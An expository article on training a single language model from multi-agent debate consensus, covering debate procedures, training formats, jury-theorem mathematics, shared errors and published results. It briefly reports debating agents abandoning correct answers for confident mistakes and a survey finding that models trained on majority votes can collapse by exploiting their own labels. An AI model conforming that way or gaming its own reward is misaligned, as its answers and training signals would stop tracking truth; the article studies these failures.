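# Turning multi-agent consensus into fine-tuning data for a single language model

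## How a group discussion becomes training data

Developers sometimes train one language model on the outcome of a discussion among several. The discussing models, called agents, are usually copies of the same system. In a procedure called multi-agent debate, they answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. The developers then train a single model on either the most common final answer or the text of the discussion, so that it answers alone roughly as the group did. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the output of a process that takes more computation. The main experiments use mathematics problems and other questions with known answers, but the procedure can produce training data just as easily from moral questions, which have no answer key.

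The usual reason for training a single model on a group discussion is to save compute. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a single model answers a question with one generated text, whereas the compute needed for a discussion grows with the total length of its messages. Three agents that each write an opening answer and one revision produce six texts instead of one. They also have to read each other's answers, and the amount of reading grows faster than the amount of writing as agents are added. If each of n agents reads all the others, each round of revision involves n(n − 1) readings, which comes to 6 for three agents and 380 for twenty. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites this quadratic growth as a reason to run the discussion once, during training, and use a single model afterwards.

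A second reason is that a model training on its own answers needs a source of better ones, and a group may supply them. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave 100 arithmetic problems to copies of ChatGPT. One copy alone solved 67 per cent, three copies that only voted solved 69 per cent, and three copies that read each other's answers and revised their own solved about 82 per cent. They already suggested distilling such debates back into the base model.

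Researchers dispute how much of this advantage comes from discussion and how much from extra computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) argues that one agent should do at least as well as a group if it can write the same amount of reasoning text. A single agent could hold the full context that the group's messages are drawn from, and by a standard result in information theory, processing a text cannot add information about the right answer. The proof assumes that each arrangement is used as well as possible, and real models may fall well short of that. It still suggests that the fair comparison for group discussion, as a source of training data, is a single model that writes as much as the whole group.

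### Cooperative and adversarial debate

In Du and colleagues' procedure, each agent first answers alone. A program then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response. It can repeat this step for further rounds. In most of their experiments, they used three agents and two rounds, counting the independent answers as the first round.

Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, but that morning his sister asks him to come with her to a hospital appointment. Three agents must decide whether he should break the promise. Agent 1 answers yes because the sister's need is greater. Agents 2 and 3 answer no because the friend has relied on the promise. Each agent then reads the other two answers and writes a new one. Agents 1 and 3 keep their positions, but agent 2 switches to yes, so a 2–1 majority for no becomes a 2–1 majority for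 yes.

Agent 2 may have switched because agent 1 gave the better argument about promises, but the wording of the prompt could also have influenced it. Du and colleagues found that agents agreed more slowly but reached better final answers when the prompt presented the other answers as additional advice than when it asked for a response based on the others' opinions. They describe the models as rather "agreeable", perhaps because of the way developers had trained them on human feedback. Du and colleagues also report that debates typically ended in a single answer, which the agents affirmed confidently even though it was sometimes wrong.

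"Debate" had an earlier and rather different meaning in AI safety. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a contest between two agents:

1. Both agents see the question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
5. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so that one agent's gain is the other's loss.

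The proposal for adversarial debate rests on the claim that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. For the promise question, one agent would argue for breaking the promise and another for keeping it, and a judge would decide the result. A debater that abandons its line of argument loses, so Agent 2's switch would count as a defeat, whereas in the cooperative procedure it creates the majority.

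Adversarial debate can also train a model that later answers alone. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, an agent can stop once it has stated its answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an eight-billion-parameter Llama model first imitates transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, then trains on its own debates to win more often before a judge model. Developers use the same training tools for cooperative debate, but there the verdict comes from a vote instead of a judge.

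### Five steps from question to trained model

The cooperative methods share a common sequence, which the promise question can follow from beginning to end.

1. **Prompts.** Developers collect questions, and at this stage they need no answers. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, used 500 training questions from each dataset. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, used 1,500.
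2. **Discussion.** The agents answer and revise. Both groups of researchers used three agents and two rounds. Copies of one model can disagree because each copy draws its words partly at random.
3. **Aggregation.** A program extracts each agent's last answer and counts. The most common answer becomes the consensus label, which the later steps treat as if it were correct. In the example the consensus label is "yes".
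4. **Selection of texts.** A program compares what the agents wrote with the consensus label and decides which texts to keep, and in what form.
5. **Training.** One model trains on the selected material. Developers can then repeat the whole sequence with the improved model as the debater.

The aggregation step always produces a label, however weakly the agents agree. Before training, three copies of a small model, Qwen-2B, reached no agreement on 45.6 per cent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and Samanta and colleagues broke such ties at random. When three agents each answer yes or no to a question, there is always a majority, and the label is the same whether the vote was 3 to 0 or 2 to 1.

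For the last step, developers choose among three families of training. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is given a prompt and an example answer, then adjusted to make each successive word of the example more probable. This form of imitation needs only good examples.

Preference training uses bad answers as well as good ones. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. A related method, KTO, uses individual answers labeled good or bad instead of pairs, which is convenient when one label is much more common than the other.

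Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. During training, the model writes several new answers to each prompt, and a program scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The "group" is this set of answers from one model, not the group of debating agents.

### What each format keeps

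Training data formats differ a good deal in which parts of the discussion they include, as the promise example shows.

| Format | What remains of the example | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the vote | The last answers of agents 1 and 2 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Opening answers that match the vote | The opening answer of agent 1 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Transcripts of a corrected answer | Agent 2's "no" followed by its "yes" | Supervised fine-tuning |
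| Transcripts of a maintained answer | Agent 1's "yes" followed by its second "yes" | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Majority-minority pairs | Agent 1 over agent 3, and agent 2 over agent 3 | DPO |
| Separately labelled answers | Agents 1 and 2 as good, agent 3 as bad | KTO |
| Reward for matching the vote | The word "yes" | GRPO |

An agent's full written reasoning is a majority trace if it ends in the consensus label and a minority trace if it ends in another answer. In the first and most direct format, the model imitates only the majority traces, so agent 3's reasoning is left out. Subramaniam and colleagues describe this as the way to train a single model on debates, but they found that final answers tend to resemble each other in style and method, so repeated training on them soon stops helping.

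Partly for that reason, their main method trains several models with separate roles. Models that write first drafts learn from opening answers that match the final vote. In the example, this rule discards the two opening answers that were "no" and keeps only agent 1's, even though it was the minority view at the time.

Critic models are trained on an agent's whole sequence of answers. Subramaniam and colleagues mix, in an adjustable proportion, sequences that started with a different answer from the vote but ended in agreement with it and sequences that agreed with it throughout. They describe the first kind as answers that the debate successfully corrected. This is true only if the vote was right, and the training data look the same either way. If the man ought to have kept his promise, agent 2's transcript is an example of giving up a correct answer after reading a mistaken one, and the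 critic learns to do the same.

Preference training is the first stage to use agent 3's reasoning, as an example of what to avoid. Samanta and colleagues pair each majority trace with each minority trace, which gives two pairs for the promise question. They use pairs so that the model can learn from differences across the whole reasoning, not just in the final answer. In a mathematics problem, the difference may well be a calculation error. In the promise question, agents 1 and 2 gave more weight to the sister's need and agent 3 gave more to the friend's reliance, so training pushes the model away from agent 3's weighting. If an agent had switched to the majority for a poor reason, its trace would still be treated as preferred.

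In Samanta and colleagues' version of GRPO, the model writes new answers, eight at a time, rather than using answers from the debate as examples. Each new answer that ends in "yes" gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. If five of the eight are "yes", the average reward is 0.625, so each "yes" is 0.375 above the average and each other answer is 0.625 below it. A "yes" gets the same reward whether its reasoning is good or bad. An answer that the choice depends on how serious the appointment is would get 0, because it doesn't match the label. Luo and colleagues use GRPO with a finer score from a second model, which they train to rate individual steps of reasoning, using labels of which steps are correct.

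None of these formats teaches the model the 2 to 1 split, though some traces of it survive in the data. A unanimous vote would have left three final answers and no pairs, so the presence of pairs shows that the agents disagreed. Samanta and colleagues also keep the other agents' earlier answers in the training prompt, where the disagreement of the opening round is visible. But the target is always a hard label, a plain "yes", rather than a soft label that would record the share of agents behind each answer, including the one in three that still answered "no".

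### Questions with and without an answer key

This loss may not matter much for a mathematics problem. If 2 of 3 agents correctly say that a sum comes to 595, there is little reason to preserve the third agent's doubts. Developers can check the vote against a known answer, and the methods differ in when they do so. Luo and colleagues compare the consensus with the known answer before training and keep only reasoning that leads to that answer. They give priority to sequences in which an agent started out wrong and recovered, and the check ensures that these "corrected" sequences do end in the right answer. Samanta and colleagues, and Subramaniam and colleagues, select their training texts by the vote alone. They use known answers afterwards, to score the trained models on 500 held-out problems.

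Known answers can also help diagnose a method that does not depend on them. *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026) trains a model on the most common answer among sampled solutions, but warns that this answer can be wrong. To measure how much wrong majority answers harmed training, it compares runs with and without a filter built from the correct answers.

None of this is possible with the promise question because it is unverifiable, meaning that no accepted procedure settles the answer. Some moral questions have answers that nearly everybody would accept. But where people really disagree, developers cannot remove a mistaken consensus before training, and they have no held-out answers to test the model against later. They can measure how often the trained model answers "yes" and how closely it follows the group of agents, but they cannot determine from this whether the man should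 have gone to the hospital.

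## What probability theory says about a majority vote as a label

Without an answer key, developers need some other reason to believe that a consensus label is probably right. The usual one is that a majority of several voters is less likely to be wrong than a single voter. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved a version of this in 1785. His jury theorem has three conditions:

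1. One of two answers is correct, however the vote turns out.
2. Every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
3. The voters err independently, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely.

Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows. If each of three voters is right with probability p, all three are right with probability p³, and exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.6, these are 0.216 and 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. A majority of 101 such voters would be right about 98 per cent of the time. But voting makes things worse when the voters are usually wrong. For p = 0.4, the majority of three is right with probability 0.352.

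Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have correct answers. Even on questions that clearly do, language-model agents are unlikely to err independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because common causes such as misleading evidence affect them all. Three copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so they have many causes in common before any discussion starts.

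### When the agents share an error

Suppose that on 80 per cent of questions each agent is right with probability 0.9. On the other 20 per cent the agents share an error, perhaps because their training data often repeated a falsehood, and each is right with probability 0.1. Within each kind of question, their answers are otherwise independent. Each agent's overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Condorcet's theorem can't be applied to this average, because the shared error means the agents' votes are not independent across the full set of questions.

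| Number of agents | Ordinary questions | Shared-error questions | All questions | All questions, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.783 | 0.832 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.009 | 0.795 | 0.886 |
| Without limit | 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 1 |

The accuracy of the majority vote cannot exceed 0.80, however many agents are added. Extra agents make the majority more likely to be right on the ordinary questions but more likely to be wrong on the shared-error questions, where the consensus label from three agents is wrong 97.2 per cent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general theorem, in which the accuracy of a very large group approaches the probability that circumstances favour the truth plus half the probability that they are neutral.

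It also explains why Condorcet's conditions are hard to satisfy together. Across all the questions, the agents are right more often than not, but their errors are correlated. The errors are independent within each kind of question, but the agents are usually wrong on one of the two kinds.

Keeping only unanimous votes does little to solve the problem when agents share errors. In the shared-error example, a unanimous vote of three is right 79.9 per cent of the time, compared with 78.3 per cent for all votes. If errors were independent and each agent scored 0.74, a unanimous vote would be right 95.8 per cent of the time. The gain is small in the shared-error example because agents who share an error are as likely to be unanimous about it as they are about the right answer to an ordinary question.

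The wrong labels also have a pattern that a model can learn. Suppose three agents label 1,000 questions. Among the 800 ordinary questions, about 22 labels are wrong, and a model that learns a general rule from the other 778 will probably not be misled by them. Among the 200 shared-error questions, about 194 labels are wrong and 6 are right, so the rule that best fits these labels is the error. Before fine-tuning, the model answered one in ten of these questions correctly. If it learns to give right and wrong answers in the same proportions as the labels, it will answer about one in 36 correctly. Its overall score will still rise from 74 to about 78 per cent, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the decline on the shared-error questions.

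How serious this is depends partly on how many wrong answers are possible. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, point out that agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are, not whether they are right. They prove that high agreement can guarantee correctness if the model's errors are spread widely enough. For instance, if no wrong answer gets more than half of the total probability of error, an answer with more than half of the model's total probability must be right. On a yes-or-no question, however, all the errors fall on the same wrong answer, so agreement short of unanimity can't guarantee correctness, and unanimity can only if we already know that the model is sometimes right.

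Khanbayov and Kurban also tried training on agreement. They drew the same data as charts in several visual styles, took a model's most common answer across the styles as the label, and fine-tuned the model on it. Accuracy fell in all five runs, by varying amounts. Earlier work on natural images had reported gains from a similar method. The experiment involved no discussion among agents, but it shows that training on consensus can lower accuracy.

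### How repeated training turns a small majority into near-certainty

Suppose a model answers yes to a question with probability p. The majority of three independent samples is yes with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³. If training makes the new model answer yes exactly as often as the majority is yes, then 3p² − 2p³ becomes the value of p for the next round when developers repeat the voting and training.

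Over five rounds, the probability of yes rises from 0.60 to 0.648, 0.716, 0.803, 0.899 and finally 0.972. If it starts at 0.40 instead, it falls to 0.028.

This is Condorcet's calculation with "yes" in place of "right", and it gives the same result whether or not yes is correct. If 60 per cent of the original model's answers were that the man should break his promise and go to the hospital, five rounds would raise the share to 97 per cent without adding any new argument. Self-consistency would increase too, with two samples from the final model agreeing 94 per cent of the time, up from 52 per cent for the original.

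*Sociophysics* (2008), a review of Galam's models of opinion and voting, derives the same formula for a hierarchy in which groups of three elect representatives, who then form groups of three to elect the next level. With enough levels, a faction that starts below one half disappears, and one that starts above it takes over completely. *Opinion Dynamics and Unifying Principles* (2022) calculates a slope of 3/2 at one half, so a small lean in either direction grows by about half each round. A model that started at 0.51 would pass 0.98 after eleven rounds. Larger groups speed this up. A vote of five takes 0.60 to 0.683 in one round, compared with 0.648 for a vote of three.

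The formula applies to a single question, or to questions that the model is equally likely to answer correctly, but not to average accuracy. In the shared-error example, accuracy would rise from 0.9 to 0.972 to 0.998 on the ordinary questions and fall from 0.1 to 0.028 to 0.002 on the shared-error questions. The average would approach 0.80, the same limit that very large groups approach without any training. Applying the formula to the starting average of 0.74 would wrongly predict a steady rise towards perfect accuracy.

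This calculation makes three strong assumptions: independent votes, binary answers and perfect imitation. Repeated samples from a fixed model on a fixed question can be independent, but the answers of agents who read one another's are not. With more than two options, the leading answer may have much less than half the votes, so the tipping point is no longer one half. Perfect imitation is probably the least realistic assumption, because the model must learn how often the majority vote is "yes", and developers may have only one majority vote per question. If the model starts with a 0.60 probability of "yes", that single label is "no" with probability 0.352, in which case a model that learned it thoroughly would switch to the minority answer immediately.

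In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) study how chance affects reinforcement learning that rewards a model for matching its own most common answer. Each question eventually "locks in" to one answer, defined as that answer reaching a probability of 95 per cent. When two answers start close together, random variation in the first few groups of samples can decide which one wins. In one simulated example, the answer that started in second place won 30 per cent of the time. This becomes less likely as the initial lead grows relative to the sampling noise. Lock-in appears to be very hard to reverse. In the question sets they kept training on for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 questions that had locked in.

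Hwang and colleagues also found that the winning answer in a real network depends on more than the initial lead. Because all the answers depend on the same weights, training that makes a third answer less likely can also change the gap between the two leading answers. They measured this effect before training three models on multiple-choice questions, and then predicted the winning answers better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes. The simple formula therefore predicts the general tendency towards one answer better than it predicts which answer will win on a particular question.

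This tendency can look like progress for a while. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that training on majority votes can improve a model at first, but that the model can then collapse as it learns to exploit its own labels. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (2020) found a related problem in much simpler classifiers, which could get stuck at a poor solution when trained repeatedly on their own labels for the same data. Fresh data helped them escape. Fresh questions would help less against a shared error, because the model would probably make the same error on those too.

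### What discussion does to independence

If the agents read each other's answers before the final vote, their final votes are dependent even if their opening answers were not. Suppose that three agents each start with a 0.6 chance of being right and then all adopt the opening majority's answer. The final vote is always unanimous, but it is right with probability 0.648, the same as a majority vote on the opening answers. A unanimous vote by three independent agents of the same accuracy would be right with probability 0.771. If instead two agents always copy the third, the vote is again unanimous but is right with probability only 0.6. A developer who saw only the final votes could not tell which of these had happened.

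Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, analyse more formally how agents influence each other. In their model, an agent infers an underlying idea, which they call a latent concept, from the question and the other agents' replies, and then answers according to that concept. Writing θ for a concept, they show that the probability of a new answer is proportional to

Σ P(new answer | θ) × P(question | θ) × P(θ) × Π P(reply | θ),

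where the sum runs over all concepts and the final product over all the replies. Without that product, the expression describes how the agent would answer alone. Each reply multiplies the weight of a concept by how well the concept explains the reply.

The replies can outweigh the question. Suppose an agent considers the correct concept four times as likely as a mistaken one, based on the question alone. It then reads ten replies, each twice as probable under the mistaken concept as under the correct one. After two replies the concepts are equally likely, and after ten the mistaken one is 256 times as likely. The formula treats these replies as ten separate pieces of evidence. But if ten copies of a model made the same mistake for the same reason, the last nine replies would add very little information.

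Estornell and Liu prove three results about this model. First, when all the agents are identical, the chance that another round changes the concept they find most likely approaches zero as the number of agents grows. Second, when many replies favour one concept, that concept comes to determine the next answer, however well another concept fits the question. Third, the expected accuracy of the debate falls as more agents share a misconception, meaning a mistaken concept that seems to them to explain most questions of some type better than the true one. The first two results concern very large groups, so they do not show that discussion is useless for the three agents typically used to produce training data. The third is the most worrying for consensus labels because it does not require a large group.

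They also tested how much models follow a majority. They gave a model eleven replies and varied how many contained a chosen answer. The more replies contained it, the more likely the model was to repeat it. Passing on only the five replies that differed most from one another reduced this effect. The test used GPT-3.5, two Llama models and a Mistral model, all from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may conform more or less.

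Mixing different models may restore some independence, but a weaker model can lower accuracy more than its diversity raises it. On Estornell and Liu's arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 scored 53 per cent alone and 88 per cent in a debate among six copies. When Mistral, which scored 13 per cent alone, replaced three of the copies, the group scored 56 per cent.

The large gain for GPT-3.5 is hard to explain if agents in a discussion only copy the majority. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models debate in almost that way, with agents that update their beliefs by counting the answers they see. Under this model, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning its expected value after the next round equals its current value. Some agents correct their mistakes and others abandon right answers, but these changes balance out on average, so the majority vote accounts for essentially all of the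 group's advantage. In the paper's experiments on several benchmarks, the average accuracy of five agents stayed almost flat from round to round.

Discussion can favour the right answer if agents respond to something better than the number of votes. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that expected belief in the right answer rises when agents report their confidence and higher confidence goes with being correct. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a theoretical result by Hu and colleagues (2025) that debate can beat a majority vote if at least one reply strongly fits the correct concept. This may be why discussion helped so much in arithmetic, where an agent can check a worked solution and see that it is better than its own. When agents cannot recognise the better argument, they have much more reason to move towards the common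 answer than the right one.

A group of agents may converge on a bias that was fairly weak in each of them. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses models from the physics of social behaviour to predict that the group will suddenly shift to a collective bias once the agents' conformity passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the agents' initial bias and on how random their answers are.

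### Majority votes on linked questions

Majority labels can also contradict one another, even if every agent reasons carefully and independently, because the answers to some questions in a training set have logical consequences for the answers to others. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show that this can happen even when each voter's own answers are consistent. They call it the discursive dilemma.

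Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to wait until tomorrow to tell a patient about a diagnosis. Three agents agree that she may wait if and only if telling the patient today would do serious harm and waiting would leave the patient's choices open. They disagree about whether the case meets these conditions.

| | Would telling the patient today do serious harm? | Would waiting leave the patient's choices open? | May the doctor wait? |
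|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If developers turned the three columns into training questions with consensus labels, the model would learn answers that together break a rule all the agents had accepted. If each agent were equally likely to give any of the four combinations of answers to the first two questions, the majority answers would be inconsistent in this way in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 per cent.

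Training on full reasoning traces does not solve the problem if the agents vote only on the last question. Agents 2 and 3 would supply the majority traces for "no", but they reject different conditions, so their traces contradict each other. Preference training would reject agent 1's trace, even though agent 1 is the only agent that agrees with the majority on both conditions.

List and Pettit prove that replacing majority voting with a different rule would not generally help. If a rule accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments, gives every voter equal weight and treats every proposition in the same way, it cannot guarantee collective judgments that are complete and consistent and that include everything that follows logically from them.

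Developers therefore have to give something up. They could have the agents vote only on the two conditions and derive the answer "yes" from the results, even though two of the three agents answered "no". They would then also have to decide which questions count as premises, which may be controversial in ethics. Or they could use all of one agent's judgments, which would be consistent but would no longer represent the group.

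Discussion could also remove contradictions from the training data if it aligned the agents' views in the way List and Pettit describe. Their result covers an odd number of voters who can be arranged in a line so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. Majority votes among them are always consistent because they match the judgments of the voter in the middle. But discussion might produce this alignment simply by making the agents copy one another, and the more consistent labels would then be no more likely to be right.

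## Supervised fine-tuning on debate answers: experiments with checkable questions

Mathematics problems let developers measure how much a model gains from consensus labels that are sometimes wrong. DebateGPT (2024), by Subramaniam and others, was an early attempt at fine-tuning on debate answers. *ACC-Debate* (2024) describes it as using debate to produce better fine-tuning data for one model that answers alone. *ACC-Debate* instead trains a team of models to work together. Subramaniam's next project, *Multiagent Finetuning*, compared a single trained model with a trained group.

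### One trained model or a group of specialists

Subramaniam and colleagues wanted accuracy to keep rising when they repeated the cycle of debate and training, so their full method never merges the agents into one model. It starts with three copies of the same model and gives each copy its own generator, which writes opening answers, and its own critic, which revises them. These specialists learn from the drafts and transcripts that match the vote, but each one trains only on texts from its own copy. The trained generators and critics then hold the next debate, and the cycle repeats.

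A weight w sets the share of a critic's training transcripts in which the copy changed its answer to match the vote. In the rest, the copy's answer matched the vote throughout. The mix matters because either kind of transcript alone could teach a bad habit. The critic would see only examples of changing an answer if w = 1, and only examples of keeping one if w = 0.

This produces six specialised models that must still debate to answer a new question, so the full method doesn't save the compute that distillation is meant to save. The single-model variant is closer to distillation, but despite its name, the "single-agent" model in the ablation experiments still debates with copies of itself at test time. Only a further version answers without debate, and it scored lower.

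The group kept improving for longer than the single model. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, five iterations raised the group's accuracy from 58.8 to 66.0 per cent with Phi-3 and from 22.5 to 28.2 per cent with Mistral. The single model's accuracy peaked after one iteration and then fell. With 500 test problems, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points. The group's total gains are therefore probably real, but a change between one iteration and the next could easily be due to chance.

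Subramaniam and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity. A model that repeatedly trains on its own majority answers settles into a narrow range of responses, much as the voting formula predicts, and further debates among its copies then add little. Separate generators learn from different texts, so their answers stay more varied. This is plausible, but the group also has six sets of weights instead of one and divides the work between drafting and revising. Training six specialists on identical data would help show how much of the gain depends on keeping them different.

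### Training models to answer alone

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, trained six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and tested each alone. They first used the debate prompt from Du and colleagues, but it barely raised accuracy. When they read the debates, they found that agents abandoned correct answers for another agent's confident mistake, which happened in 28 per cent of debates among three copies of Qwen-1.5B. Agents also preferred the longer of two explanations even when its logic was weaker.

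In the paper's own prompting strategy, Reflect-Critique-Refine, each agent states why its current answer could be wrong, names a flaw in the reasoning of exactly two other agents, and may then change its answer only if it adds a new step of reasoning. On GSM-Plus, a harder version of the GSM8K set of grade-school word problems, this cut the average rate of unreasoned switches to wrong answers from 0.28 to 0.13 and raised debate accuracy by 3.7 points on average. The prompts in the paper's appendix, however, are looser than this description. They instruct agents to look for errors and then defend, correct or adopt an answer, but don't require two criticisms or a new step, so it is hard to know which instruction made the difference.

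The agents debate for up to five rounds and stop as soon as they all agree. A program then stores the question, the consensus label and a condensed version of the reasoning. The main training method is GRPO, with a reward of 2 points for matching the label, 0.5 for using the required format and up to 0.5 for brevity. The reward doesn't depend on the stored reasoning, so an answer can earn the 2 points for matching the label even if its reasoning is nothing like the agents'.

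Srivastava and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the debate answers, the most direct form of distillation. It was the least successful of the three training methods they compared.

| Accuracy on GSM-Plus (per cent) | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-3B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model before training | 42.0 | 61.8 | 68.6 |
| Vote of three samples, no debate | 52.1 | 64.1 | 70.5 |
| Debate | 53.3 | 68.0 | 74.2 |
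| One model after supervised fine-tuning | 47.3 | 58.3 | 67.9 |
| One model after DPO | 51.3 | 64.3 | 69.9 |
| One model after GRPO, headline score | 55.9 | 69.5 | 74.7 |
| One model after GRPO, average of six runs | 47.0 | 66.9 | 71.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning helped the smallest model but made the other two worse, even though the debates were more accurate than any of the models alone. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Imitation trains a model to reproduce particular texts word by word, including those that reach a wrong consensus, whereas GRPO lets it reach the label through text it generates itself. But the result is hard to reconcile with that of Subramaniam and colleagues, whose single model improved for one iteration. The two projects used different models and selected their training texts differently, and neither isolated the cause of the difference.

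The comparison probably also makes GRPO look better than it is. For each model and dataset, Srivastava and colleagues tried six combinations of training length and sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. In 15 of 18 cases, the headline score is the highest of the six test scores. A developer without an answer key could not pick the most accurate run this way.

The headline result is an average gain of 8.9 points on GSM-Plus, but the average gain over all 36 runs is 4.9 points. One of the headline scores, 78.88 per cent for Qwen-14B, is 3 points higher than the best run in the detailed results, possibly because of a misprint. Still, 32 of the 36 runs beat the starting model, so the improvement doesn't depend on a few lucky settings.

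Fine-tuning helped less on GSM8K, where only 17 of 36 runs beat the starting model and Qwen-7B got worse in all six of its runs. Srivastava and colleagues inspected Qwen-7B's training texts and concluded that the texts relied too much on shortcuts, which hurt the model on easier questions. Longer training sometimes made accuracy collapse. After 10,000 steps, Llama-3B fell from 73 per cent to about 3 per cent at both temperatures, and Llama-8B fell from 82 per cent to 0.15 per cent at one of them. Scores this low suggest that the models had stopped giving usable answers, since a model that merely reasoned badly would still get some grade-school problems right.

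### How much the discussion contributes

Developers could skip the debate if plain voting produces equally good labels. Samanta and colleagues argue that debate provides a richer training signal than a single round of voting. Srivastava and colleagues' results support this on GSM-Plus for the three models in the table. Their results don't clearly support it on GSM8K, where a vote of three independent samples beat the debate score in the main results for all six models.

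The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting debate scores. For the two largest Qwen models, the scores labeled three-agent in the main results match the two-agent scores in a later table. On GSM8K, the three-agent debate scores in that table are higher than the voting scores for three of the four Qwen models, by at most 1.4 points. On GSM-Plus, they are much higher for Qwen-3B and Qwen-7B but slightly lower for Qwen-14B.

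Another experiment compared training data with and without the questions on which the agents agreed immediately. Qwen-3B scored 69.5 per cent on GSM-Plus after training on all the questions, but 62.7 per cent after training only on those that had led to at least one round of discussion. The 1.5B and 7B models also did better with the full set. Some of this advantage must come from having more examples, because training on a random sample of 2,000 questions gave even worse results. But agreement without discussion evidently supplied useful labels too. Srivastava and colleagues didn't train a model on the votes of agents who never debated, which would have been the most direct test.

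### Why a second round rarely helps

Srivastava and colleagues repeated the cycle for four models on both mathematics sets. The best second-round score did not exceed the headline score from the first round in any of the eight cases. The second-round runs were shorter, at 5,000 steps or fewer, but even among runs of the same length, the second round beat the first in only two cases, both by less than a point.

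This looks like the plateau that Subramaniam and colleagues found, but Srivastava and colleagues have a different explanation. They think the model drifts too far from its starting point and loses abilities it already had. They measured drift with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. For Qwen-1.5B, the divergence between successive models was 0.37 at a temperature of 1 but 0.11 at a temperature of 0, and the model forgot less when it drifted less.

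Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes answers less random, should make the second round worse if a shortage of varied answers caused the plateau, and better if drift caused it. After 5,000 steps, Qwen-1.5B scored 72.2 per cent on GSM8K at a temperature of 0.2 and 68.5 per cent at 0.8, which fits the drift explanation. On GSM-Plus, however, it scored 48.0 per cent at 0.2 and 50.1 per cent at 0.8. Llama-3B did far better at the lower temperature on GSM8K, but on GSM-Plus it collapsed to about 25 per cent at both temperatures.

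Temperature is an imperfect test of the diversity explanation, because a model can phrase the same idea in many ways. Drift and lost diversity could also occur together, since a model that concentrates on one kind of answer has moved away from where it started. Both sets of experiments show that developers should not expect gains to accumulate over several rounds of training on a single model's own consensus. In the cases so far, the first round produced nearly all of the benefit.

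### Learning from discussions among stronger models

A model can also learn from a discussion it took no part in. In *MAGDi*, Chen, Saha and colleagues (2024) recorded discussions among GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2 and used them to train much smaller models. The three teacher models revised their answers for up to three rounds, stopping early if they agreed. This produced 1,000 discussions for each of five sets of commonsense, science and mathematics questions.

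MAGDi stores each discussion as a graph. Every answer is a point, and arrows connect it to the answers that the agents wrote after reading it. With three agents and one round of revision, the graph has six points and nine arrows. Chen and colleagues then mark each point as correct or incorrect. Unlike the two methods above, this labelling uses known answers, so the student isn't trained to imitate a mistake that all the teachers made.

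Training has three parts. The student first learns to reproduce the correct answers, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It also learns to give each correct answer a higher internal score than each incorrect one from the same discussion, with a penalty whenever the gap is smaller than a fixed margin. Finally, a small extra network combines the student's representation of each answer with those of the answers connected to it, and predicts which answers are correct. The errors in these predictions are also used to adjust the student. After training, Chen and colleagues remove the extra network, and the student answers from the question alone.

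They added these elements one at a time, so the results show what each contributed to Mistral-7B's average accuracy across the five sets.

| Training material | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.2 |
| GPT-4's correct answers | 52.3 |
| All three teachers' correct opening answers | 53.8 |
| The same, plus correct answers written after discussion | 54.8 |
| The same, plus incorrect answers for contrast | 55.5 |
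| The same, plus the structure of the discussion | 56.9 |

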